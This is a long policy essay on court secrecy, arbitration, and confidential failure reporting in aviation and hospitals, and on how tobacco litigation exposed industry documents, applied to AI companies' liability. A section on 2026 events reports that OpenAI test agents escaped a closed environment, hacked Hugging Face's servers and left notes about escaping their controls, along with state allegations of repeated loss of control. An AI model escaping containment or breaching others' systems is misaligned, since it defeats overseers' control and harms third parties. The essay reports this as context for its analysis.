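The best factual point on this side is that courts, the alternative to arbitration, can also keep evidence secret. In October 2000, nine-year-old Gus Barber died on a family hunting trip in Montana when his mother's Remington rifle fired as she released the safety. She insisted she had not touched the trigger. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Montana family had sued Remington years earlier, after the same model shot a boy in both legs. The file in that case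 held evidence that Remington had known of the defect for decades, but a federal court had sealed it. "Had there not been secrecy, Gus might be alive," his father told the researchers.

Reuters tried to find out how common such cases are. *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (2019), given to a House subcommittee, describes the method. Reuters used machine learning to search 90 million docket entries from 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016, and found that judges had allowed sealed filings in at least 65 percent of product liability cases. Four reporters then spent months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest coordinated proceedings over defective products from the previous 20 years. These proceedings contained nearly 250,000 cases.

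Companies or plaintiffs had filed health and safety information under seal in 55 of the 115 proceedings, according to Reuters (2019). Levine and Girion told Congress that the judge gave no explanation for the sealing in 85 percent of the proceedings where they found it. Reuters reported in *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* that the protective order expressly allowed some sharing in only three of the 55.

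The reporters could not read the sealed documents. They worked out the contents from unredacted passages and other public filings, so 55 may be too low. They also found that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges in a handful of cases had allowed sealing. This doesn't establish how many of these people would have escaped harm if the records had been open, since some would have taken the drug or driven the car anyway.

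*Secrecy by Stipulation* covers the earlier stage, when the parties exchange documents that never reach the court file. It examines stipulated protective orders, which both sides request together. Engstrom and colleagues had docket records for 2.2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2012. They hand-coded 2,250 entries that mentioned protective orders, then trained a program to classify the rest.

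About 45 percent of requests for protective orders were joint. Judges turned down only 4.1 percent of the joint requests, even counting partial refusals and moot requests. Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 54 percent had never refused one. The researchers also read 300 of the granted orders. In 68 percent, the judge did not mention the good-cause standard, and 83 percent contained no specific assessment of why the parties needed secrecy.

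This is strong evidence against Miller's picture of judges who carefully weigh each request. It is weaker evidence that the judges broke the law, because federal appeals courts disagree about what the law requires. In the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, a judge may enter a stipulated order without finding good cause, and the company has to justify the secrecy only if someone challenges it later. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where most leading American AI companies are based, so the parties in many AI lawsuits will be able to agree on confidentiality without giving a judge a reason.

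Sealing is supposed to be harder, because once a document becomes part of the court record, most circuits require a compelling reason to seal it, and the judge must explain the decision document by document. *Sealed Document*, by Engstrom and colleagues, used a similar method on more than 2 million cases filed between 2005 and 2011 and found that judges granted about 90 percent of motions to seal.

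A high success rate could mean that lawyers who expect a strict judge file only strong requests. The researchers acknowledge this, so they read more than 600 sealing orders. Half cited no legal standard, and most of the rest cited the wrong one, usually the easier good-cause test for protective orders. Only 3 percent contained a specific finding of fact. These results suggest that neither lawyers nor judges screened the requests carefully.

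Part of the explanation is that judges seldom hear from an opponent. About three-quarters of the requests drew neither express agreement nor opposition. Engstrom and colleagues cite research by Elizabeth Rowe, who found that third parties intervened to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3 percent of federal cases with a sealing motion. When someone does object, the parties may claim far less secrecy. In one case, a trial judge let the parties seal 8,000 pages, but on appeal they tried to protect only one. Local court rules don't help much either. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), only eleven federal districts, or 12 percent, have rules that state a specific sealing standard for civil cases in line with their circuit's law.

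In the same data, only about 3 percent of all civil cases had even one sealed document, and about 10 percent of those that reached summary judgment did. Reuters' figure of 65 percent for product liability cases is much higher, partly because these cases more often involve internal company records. Mass litigation may also inflate it, if one sealed filing in a coordinated proceeding counts for thousands of cases. Either way, secrecy seems to be most common in the kind of case that would matter most for AI failures. Both docket studies end in 2014, before any lawsuits over chatbots.

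### What laws against court secrecy have done

Several states tried to limit court secrecy around 1990. Texas changed its Rule 76a so that judges may seal documents about public health and safety only if the private interest outweighs the public one and no less restrictive order would protect that private interest. The rule also covers some discovery that was never filed with the court. One lawyer who opposed it wrote that legitimate businesses would locate elsewhere while "thieves and pirates" sought asylum in Texas, but many legitimate businesses still operate there.

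In *General Tire v. Kepple* (1998), however, the Texas Supreme Court held that a judge need not hold a hearing on whether unfiled discovery falls under the rule unless someone in the case argues that it does. This weakens the rule because a plaintiff's lawyer who has already agreed to confidentiality has no reason to raise the question.

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids court orders that conceal a "public hazard", which it defines as something that has caused and is likely to cause injury. A chatbot that recommends dangerous doses could well qualify, but software that pays a bill twice probably wouldn't, since the law seems to target physical danger. The act also voids contract terms that conceal a public hazard. On its face, this could apply to a confidentiality term in an arbitration clause, although a company would surely argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the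 Florida law.

There is little evidence of what either rule has achieved. FindLaw's *Confidential Settlements Should Be Banned in California*, an advocacy article, credits the Florida law with stopping tobacco companies from hiding documents when the state sued them in 1994. The same documents were coming out in other ways at the time, so it's hard to say how much the law contributed. A proper test would compare sealing in Florida and Texas state courts with sealing in the courts of similar states, before and after each rule took effect.

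Congress held its first hearing on secrecy in litigation in 1989 but has not passed a law to limit it. A bill that followed the hearing would only have let parties share health and safety evidence with regulators despite a protective order. Members introduced versions of a Sunshine in Litigation Act every few years until the late 2010s, and all failed. After Reuters published its findings in 2019, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee said he would reintroduce the act, but Engstrom and colleagues found no sign that he did. Legislators in California and Washington, D.C., introduced similar bills in 2022, and neither became law.

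Reformers then turned to the committee that drafts the federal rules of civil procedure. In 2020 the law professor Eugene Volokh, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed a new Rule 5.3, which would let any member of the public ask a court to unseal a document at any time. Sealed documents would also open automatically 60 days after a case ended unless someone renewed the seal. In the 2026 draft of *Sealed Document*, Engstrom and colleagues expected the committee to leave the rules unchanged. Opponents of the proposal often cite a study by the Federal Judicial Center, which found that courts had completely sealed only 0.2 percent of federal civil cases. But the study counted a case as open if any information about it was public, even if every important exhibit was secret.

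Settlements are the one area where researchers have measured the effect of a law against secrecy. They are usually hard to study, since academics don't know how many claims end in nondisclosure agreements or what these agreements typically say, as Stanford Law School (2026) notes in a policy brief. California's STAND Act, passed in 2018, stops parties who settle a filed case about sexual harassment, sex discrimination or sexual abuse from hiding the facts of the claim, though they can still keep the amount secret. Opponents of such laws had long warned that companies would stop settling if they couldn't buy silence.

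*Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) found that cases still settled when the law made secrecy unavailable. Employment lawyers said in interviews that the law did not seem to have lowered settlement amounts either, though the researchers call this evidence more tentative. This evidence matters most for the theory of settlement, because Daughety and Reinganum's model predicts that a company will pay extra for secrecy. The first victim should therefore receive somewhat less when a law forbids it, and interviews could easily miss a modest drop.

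It is uncertain whether the result carries over to AI products. An employer who settles a harassment claim usually faces only a few possible further claims, while an AI company may fear claims from thousands of users with the same complaint. The AI company would have more to lose from openness and might take more cases to trial. The public would learn more from those trials than from the settlements. The law also does nothing about claims that never reach a court or an agency.

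### What an open court still adds

The defenders are right that a lawsuit against an AI company would probably leave most of its records secret. But arbitration can still keep the public from learning something important, because judges sometimes refuse to seal records, and even one refusal can reveal a serious problem. In 2014 a Missouri judge in a class action against Remington declined to seal documents showing that the company had known about a defect in its rifle's trigger since the late 1940s. Remington then recalled the rifles. Levine and Girion testified that by then people had blamed the defect for nearly 200 deaths.

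Judges can also unseal records that they or other judges have sealed. For about a decade, courts kept secret General Motors records on how stronger roofs would save lives in rollover crashes. A Los Angeles judge released them in 2004 because plaintiffs wanted to share them with regulators, and the federal government tightened its roof standard in 2009. West Virginia sued the opioid maker Purdue Pharma in 2001, and the judge unsealed the evidence only after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on some of it in 2016. These disclosures came very late, but an outsider can ask a court to unseal its file years after a case ends, whereas arbitration normally leaves no public file. The main exception is when one side asks a court to enforce or overturn an award, and even then the court usually receives the award without the evidence behind it.

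Gus Barber's father eventually used this right. In 2012 a federal judge in Montana granted part of his request to unseal the earlier family's case against Remington. If that family had gone to arbitration, he would have had no court file to ask for.

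## The case for failure reports that cannot be used in court

The court secrecy in the Remington cases kept evidence from people who could have acted on it. Some safety specialists defend a different kind of confidentiality because they think it brings out facts that people would otherwise withhold. Under this arrangement, someone who made or saw a mistake describes it to investigators, and in return the law limits how anyone can use that account.

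McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, makes this argument about AI. He founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies would share their own cases. Eight years after he started work on it, they mostly don't. He thinks they fear discovery, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use an honest, detailed account of why a model failed against them. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm, though a lawyer can request those too. McGregor gives no figures, so his explanation still needs testing.

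### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. After the investigation revealed this gap, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a confidential reporting program, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA.

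The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so pilots have little reason to confess their mistakes to it. In 1975 the FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which has no such power, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can write to NASA about a hazard, including one they caused. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so NASA staff can call with questions. They then return the strip without keeping a copy and delete anything else that would identify the people involved. NASA publishes its findings, and the FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

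Reporting also gives pilots limited immunity. Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace by mistake and the FAA finds out from radar. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she sent NASA a report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them. Pilots often file to get this immunity, according to AOPA. NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports since 1976, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

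The reports can't show how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report theirs. The protection is also narrower than an AI company would want, since it shields individuals from their regulator but gives the airline no immunity when passengers sue. A report without names is still hard to use in a case about a particular flight. The system's popularity suggests that employees will report mistakes if the regulator promises not to punish them, but it is much weaker evidence about companies that fear damages suits.

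The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and publishes its conclusions. Under a separate law in the U.S. Code, "no part of a report of the Board" about an accident can serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over it. After a United airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the plaintiffs planned to use the board's report at trial. United and General Electric, which had made the engines, asked the judge to exclude the entire report, according to a 1991 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

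The rule can also limit expert testimony. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a Washington State case where the judge struck both the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. Lawyers can sometimes use the facts that investigators collected. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* advises that "at most" the factual portions are admissible, and never the board's opinion about the probable cause.

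Under this law, anyone can still read the board's report, and a lawyer who learns from it that an engine part cracked knows which records to request and which engineers to question. But the plaintiffs have to prove the defect again with their own experts, which is expensive. In exchange, the manufacturer's engineers can help the board find the cause with less fear that its conclusions will decide the lawsuit.

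Under a similar rule for AI, the public could read an investigator's report on a chatbot's dosing error, but the injured child's lawyers couldn't show it to a jury. They could still demand the company's test results through discovery. By contrast, an arbitration clause keeps the dispute private without requiring anyone to explain the failure.

### A stronger shield for hospitals

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and argued that fear of lawsuits discouraged staff from reporting them. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can now send reports and analyses of errors to outside bodies called patient safety organizations, which compare cases from many hospitals and advise on prevention. With narrow exceptions, lawyers can't obtain this material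 through discovery or use it as evidence. Anyone who knowingly discloses it without permission can be fined.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two vials look alike. The act doesn't protect original medical records, so the patient's lawyers can get the chart and question the nurse under oath. But they can't get the analysis that the hospital prepared for its patient safety organization, which might mention four earlier mix-ups with the same vials. The charts of those four patients still exist, but the lawyers wouldn't know whose to ask for, so the act can keep them from finding evidence of a recurring failure.

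Hospitals have a reason to claim this protection for as many documents as possible, and courts have had to set limits. In 2017 Florida's supreme court held that a hospital could not use the act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. The federal health department had taken a similar position in guidance the year before.

There is little evidence that the act made patients safer. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. But hospitals can value the program without making fewer errors. Patients also learn less from this arrangement than air passengers do from NASA and the NTSB, because they can't read what their own hospital reported.

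### Do lawsuits stop hospitals from looking?

Research on hospitals suggests that critics of discovery overstate how much the fear of it discourages hospitals from investigating their mistakes. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013) draws on a survey of more than 400 people who work on hospital risk and patient safety, and on 35 in-depth interviews. In a summary published by UCLA, her university, Schwartz writes that hospitals used to be secretive about errors but have become more open. More than 95 percent of the hospitals in the study used information from lawsuits in their safety work, according to an article by Schwartz quoted by GlobalTort.

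A hospital can learn from a lawsuit what its own staff did. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, gives the example of a surgeon who unknowingly leaves a sponge inside a patient. The surgeon can't report the error, and the hospital may first hear of it years later. Staff also fail to report errors they do know about. Schwartz cites a study of three hospitals with recognized patient safety programs, where 90 percent of harmful events went unreported. Most people in her own survey said that discovery at least sometimes gave them useful new information.

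These results count against the idea that lawsuits and openness can't coexist, but they don't show that hospitals would be just as open without legal protection. Schwartz attributes the change partly to laws that keep internal discussions of error confidential and laws that make hospitals tell patients about mistakes. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, pointed out that the response rate leaves some doubt about how typical the hospitals were, and that most respondents were risk managers. Respondents judged whether lawsuits were useful for safety work, but Schwartz did not measure whether patients came to less harm.

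Other evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits explains little, if any, of the underreporting. Schwartz (2013) wrote in the *New York Times* that studies had shown the threat of litigation did not cause underreporting in medicine. Some hospitals now tell patients about errors and offer compensation before anyone sues. Researchers who studied these programs wrote in HuffPost that the hospitals tracked and investigated many more harmful events than they otherwise would have. They added that only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured by negligence file claims, so a hospital that records an error is unlikely to be sued over it.

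Organizations can also ignore their failures for reasons unrelated to discovery. Schwartz found that few police departments learn from the lawsuits against them. She thinks most departments lack the incentives and staff to do so, and don't consider lawsuits a useful source of information. In four places, auditors compared closed lawsuit files with the departments' internal investigations and found the lawsuit files far more complete. Promising confidentiality would do little to help a department learn from its failures if it doesn't want to know about them.

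### What companies avoid writing down

Companies have asked judges to protect internal safety reviews, arguing that disclosure would discourage them, but judges have mostly refused. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit did not let a cruise line withhold its safety committee's meeting records from an injured crew member. The judges reasoned that companies have plenty of other reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. This is plausible, but the judges had no more data than McGregor has. Meta's decision to halt some of its research, revealed in the social media lawsuits, is a possible counterexample.

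The best evidence that companies write less because they fear lawsuits comes from the antitrust cases against Google. In general, a company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but until then it can delete messages on a routine schedule. Google set many internal chats to disappear after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and it left that setting in place after litigation had begun. In 2023 Judge James Donato, in a case brought by Epic Games and others, found that Google had intended to subvert the discovery process. He allowed the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google.

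In the government's case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He found that Google had trained its employees not to create bad evidence, but he imposed no sanctions. In the advertising case a year later, Judge Leonie Brinkema also criticized Google for misusing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice. Her criticism matters for McGregor's proposal that in-house lawyers turn AI incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability, because a company could follow the proposal honestly or use it as cover for copying a lawyer on every embarrassing message.

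The judges' findings show that a company can change what its employees write because it expects to be sued. But the findings concern messages about competition, and none of the judges found that Google had run fewer safety tests. Testing a new model thoroughly without recording the results is much harder than keeping the words "market share" out of a chat.

The claim that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, destroyed evidence is only an allegation by OpenAI, which xAI had sued for allegedly trying to thwart competition. In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that xAI had directed its employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages, even while it was planning to sue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, but as xAI's opponent, OpenAI had a strong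 incentive to describe it that way. Even if the allegation is true, xAI was the one suing, so the case would reveal little about whether fear of being sued discourages safety research.

### When OpenAI's own reports became evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

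OpenAI kept publishing reports of its failures anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report from August in which the company admitted missing several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on June 27. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how the company would disclose cases of models acting against its intentions, along with six reports of such behavior. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally.

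Four weeks later, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face to support their claims about rogue agents. Lawyers at other AI companies have probably noticed that such admissions can be used against the company that makes them.

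General warnings can end up in a complaint too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies in November, quotes chief executives on the risk of catastrophe and the warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. But leaving out that warning could also have led to a lawsuit, because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main risks.

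Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that opponents may compare every incident disclosure required by the new state laws with what a company tells its investors and customers. A company could respond by admitting less, as far as the law allows. It could also make more modest claims about safety, which would leave fewer discrepancies for a plaintiff to find.

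No study or count has shown that AI companies have published less since the October suits, and the little evidence that exists suggests otherwise. In early November OpenAI published research which found that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general cited that research when he sued the company on November 16.

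Less than two months have passed since the October suits, which is too little time to settle the question. OpenAI also could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face incident, since by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A better test would be whether, over a year or more, the company publishes fewer of the failures that only it knows about, or describes them in less detail.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published its own technical report and an independent one, and had engaged constructively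 with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has decided who is right, and even if California is, its allegation doesn't show that lawsuits made OpenAI more secretive.

### What aviation has besides confidentiality

Aviation's protections would not have helped OpenAI much. The NTSB rule covers what government investigators write, so it does not protect an airline's own published account of a crash. The rule also applies only to suits for damages, whereas California mainly wants penalties and a court order to change how OpenAI operates.

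Aviation's confidential reports supplement compulsory ones. Under the FAA's circular, the NASA program doesn't replace any report that other rules require, and the FAA still acts on violations it discovers elsewhere. Its inspectors can examine aircraft and records without waiting for an accident. Schwartz notes that the FAA also requires a report and an investigation whenever an incident on an airplane causes death, serious injury or damage to the aircraft. If someone defies the NTSB's investigators, the U.S. Code allows the board to ask the Attorney General to go to court.

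Passengers and their families can also sue, and their lawyers still find things the investigators missed. Schwartz quotes two writers on air disaster litigation who say important facts "are still often first discovered" in discovery, despite the NTSB's excellent reputation. At least one of them is an aviation attorney and has an interest in saying so. But Schwartz also points to gaps in the compulsory reports. For example, airlines don't have to report some turbulence incidents and emergency descents, and may learn of them only when a passenger sues.

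Other industries must also choose how to combine these methods. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory reporting. The Institute for Law & AI argues for mandatory reporting of serious AI failures because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose them.

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI, and existing AI reporting laws cover only the most serious failures. If Congress kept AI companies' failure reports out of court today, companies with arbitration clauses would gain a second layer of protection without accepting inspections or independent investigations. A system closer to aviation's would protect an engineer who reports a dosing error to an outside body within ten days, but leave the company's test results open to discovery.

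## What tobacco lawsuits revealed and how the documents became public

Smokers could sue cigarette makers from 1954 onward, and no arbitration clause prevented them. For forty years they collected no money and saw few of the companies' records. Most of the records that are now public came out between 1994 and 1998, through a leak and lawsuits by state governments.

### Forty years of lost cases

The first tobacco suits followed studies in the early 1950s that linked smoking to lung cancer. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that the companies handed over virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. The companies told juries that nobody had proved the link. In 1960 a jury rejected a suit over the death of a smoker named Lartigue, and an appeals court later explained that a manufacturer is not "an insurer against the unknowable."

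By then R.J. Reynolds, one of the companies in that case, had a 1953 survey in which its own scientist Claude Teague concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), who were Minnesota's trial lawyers, argue in *Decades of Deceit* that such documents would surely have changed the verdict. This probably goes too far, since Teague was reviewing research that the family's lawyers could also have cited. But the survey would have made it much harder to call the danger unknowable.

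The companies also made these cases very expensive. A Reynolds lawyer boasted in 1988 that the company had won by making its opponents spend all their money. Confidentiality orders stopped smokers' lawyers from sharing what they obtained, so each had to start from scratch.

Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, sued Liggett and other companies in 1983. A protective order kept the companies' documents from the public and from smokers' lawyers in other cases, until Judge H. Lee Sarokin loosened it. In 1986 an appeals court held that he had wrongly relied on the First Amendment, but that the companies still had to show good cause for secrecy. Sarokin issued a new order under that test, and in 1987 the appeals court let it stand.

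The companies produced about 1.7 million pages in the 1980s cases, according to Walburn. In 1988 a jury awarded Cipollone's husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award and the family dropped the case in 1992. That year, in a related case, Sarokin wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation," and the appeals court removed him from that case. The legal scholar Robert Rabin also wrote in 1992 that new lawsuits were unlikely to turn up egregious evidence of a cover-up. The plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw in 1993 because it could no longer afford the litigation.

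### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. He sorted the company's documents for its defense against smokers' lawsuits and secretly copied about 4,000 pages, which became public in 1994. An anonymous sender mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university's library. Brown & Williamson sued to have the papers removed and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

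In one of the papers, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The US surgeon general did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies still told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The leak bypassed the courts, but it probably wouldn't have happened without lawsuits. Brown & Williamson's lawyers had gathered the company's most damaging documents in one place because smokers were suing.

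### How Minnesota got 35 million pages

In August 1994, Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry, partly to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' favorite defense against individual plaintiffs, that they had chosen to smoke, was harder to use against a state.

The tobacco companies offered to hand over only what they had already produced in other cases, and many lawyers thought that was enough. Minnesota refused. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, according to Ciresi and colleagues, and eventually gave Minnesota more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. Together, the companies produced about 35 million pages. Much of this material was useless, and Walburn recalls going through thousands of pages about tobacco beetles.

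Minnesota needed the companies' own indexes to find relevant documents among millions of pages. The companies' lawyers had started cataloguing documents because of the Cipollone case, and Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on the work. The companies first denied having any relevant indexes, then argued that these were lawyers' preparation for trial, which the other side normally can't see. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick estimated that five lawyers working twelve-hour days would need nine years to read nine million pages. He ordered the companies to hand over basic facts about each document, such as its date, author, recipient and title, but let them black out their lawyers' opinions. Minnesota got the indexes after sixteen months, eight orders and appeals as far as the US Supreme Court, and its lawyers could then see which documents existed and request the ones they wanted.

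The companies were still withholding more than 230,000 documents, claiming attorney-client privilege and similar protections. The crime-fraud exception removes this privilege if the client used the lawyer's help to commit or plan a crime or fraud. Under Minnesota law, the side seeking the documents must present preliminary evidence that the communication furthered a crime or fraud and was closely related to it. It doesn't have to prove the fraud as it would at trial.

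Minnesota's lawyers began with a January 1954 newspaper advertisement in which cigarette makers promised to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate closely with public health officials. Minnesota then used documents it already had to argue that the companies' lawyers had helped them break this promise. Industry lawyers had chosen some of the research projects. Scientists had sent unwelcome findings through the legal department so that the companies could claim the findings were confidential legal communications.

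Fitzpatrick accepted this preliminary case in May 1997 and gave the companies a chance to rebut it before a special master, a lawyer appointed to review the documents. The judge estimated that one lawyer would need more than six years to check every document, so he sorted them by subject, and the special master read a sample from each category.

In February 1998, a few weeks into the trial, the special master recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, or roughly one in six. He relied on the crime-fraud exception for some, but many had never been privileged because they contained science, not legal advice. *Court rules tobacco documents be released* (Stawicki, 1998) reported in March that the companies had lost in the state appeals court and would go to the Minnesota Supreme Court. They lost there too, and the US Supreme Court refused to block the release on April 6. The companies settled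 on May 8, just before the case went to the jury.

### What the documents added to published science

The public could learn from the surgeon general's 1964 report that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies' internal documents showed what the companies believed and why they designed cigarettes as they did.

In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, visited the American tobacco companies and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1998 the chief executive of Philip Morris testified that he did not know whether smoking causes disease. Published studies could show that the industry's denials were wrong, but the 1958 report is evidence that people inside the industry knew better. It is still only the visitors' summary of what others told them.

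In 1973, Reynolds studied why Marlboro, a Philip Morris brand, was selling so well. It found that Marlboro smoke was less acidic, which left more of the nicotine in a "free" form that smokers absorb quickly and feel as a kick. Reynolds concluded that Philip Morris had done this on purpose. Other evidence in the Minnesota case showed that Philip Morris had been treating tobacco with ammonia, which makes the smoke less acidic, since about 1965. A chemist outside the industry could have measured the acidity but would not have known whether it was deliberate. In another 1973 document, Reynolds discussed changing the acidity of its own cigarettes "to assure RJR a larger segment of the youth market."

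These papers are better evidence of what Reynolds wanted than of ammonia's effects. In some later experiments, smokers absorbed no more nicotine from cigarettes with more ammonia than from those with less.

Other documents help explain why some research was missing from the scientific literature. Reynolds opened an animal laboratory in 1967, and early results showed emphysema in mice that had inhaled smoke. In 1970 Reynolds abruptly closed the laboratory and fired 26 scientists. The company said it had business reasons. A memo in British American Tobacco's files instead describes a complaint from the president of Philip Morris and a "tacit agreement" among American companies not to do such research in-house. The special master found that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of an agreement.

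The tobacco records also support the claim that fear of lawsuits discourages safety research, and more strongly than the Google cases do. British visitors reported in 1964 that the risk of costly damages influenced the American companies' actions far more than anything else. They thought the lawyers' caution discouraged "constructive or bold approaches to smoking and health problems." In 1984 Philip Morris shut down a nicotine research program around the time its outside lawyers warned that such work could hurt it in court. A later legal memo attributes the shutdown to the warning, but this is an inference, and its writer found no document confirming it.

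These companies might have done more of this research if it had been kept out of court, but they had an unusually strong reason not to. Honest research would have shown that their main product was dangerous, and they couldn't make a safe cigarette. By contrast, an AI company that discovers a dosing error can usually fix it and keep selling the chatbot.

### How the settlements opened the files

Besides payment, Minnesota's settlement required the companies to keep two document depositories open to the public for ten years, one in Minneapolis and one, for British American Tobacco, in Guildford, England. Without this requirement, most of the 35 million pages would have stayed private.

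In November 1998, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major American tobacco companies. The agreement (Idaho Attorney General, 2018) required the companies to support lifting protective orders in the states' cases, except for documents they still claimed were privileged, confidential or private. The companies had to put the documents they produced for the states on public websites within 180 days and pay for searchable indexes. Until June 2010, they also had to add documents they produced in new lawsuits over smoking and health. They could withhold trade secrets, privileged documents and anything still under a court's secrecy order.

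The federal government had also sued the companies for racketeering. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had misled the public for years about the dangers of smoking, and she extended their duty to publish internal documents until 2021.

A permanent copy mattered because a company could take down its website once its legal duty to maintain it ended. UCSF opened its archive in 2002 with money from a foundation that the settlement had created. The archive began with 40 million pages that the companies had given to the state attorneys general. By November 2024 it held 17,893,389 documents, many of them several pages long (Glantz, 2024, *UCSF adds 151k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco Documents Library*). About 2.9 million came from the e-cigarette company Juul, which had agreed to disclosure when it settled with North Carolina in 2021. The Juul collection has since grown to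 4.9 million (Glantz, *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*), so the whole archive probably now holds nearly 20 million.

State attorneys general also used settlement terms to make documents public in opioid cases. In 2021, the consulting firm McKinsey settled with most states over its work for opioid makers and agreed to make its documents public. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened an opioid archive that year.

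The tobacco files have been useful well beyond the original lawsuits. Minnesota's lawyers had copied only 1 or 2 percent of the pages in the Minneapolis depository to use at trial, and every other state then suing the industry got a set of the copies. Many later cases also used this selection, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Collections*. By January 2023 the library had counted 1,145 publications that cited its documents from tobacco and other industries (UCSF Industry Documents Library, 2023).

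Some of this research covers subjects that had little to do with the American lawsuits. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* compared British American Tobacco's internal sales figures with official Chinese import data and found signs of large-scale smuggling, which the company's papers called "transit" trade. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* used the archive and trial testimony to trace who wrote reports published under the names of an advertising association and an academic.

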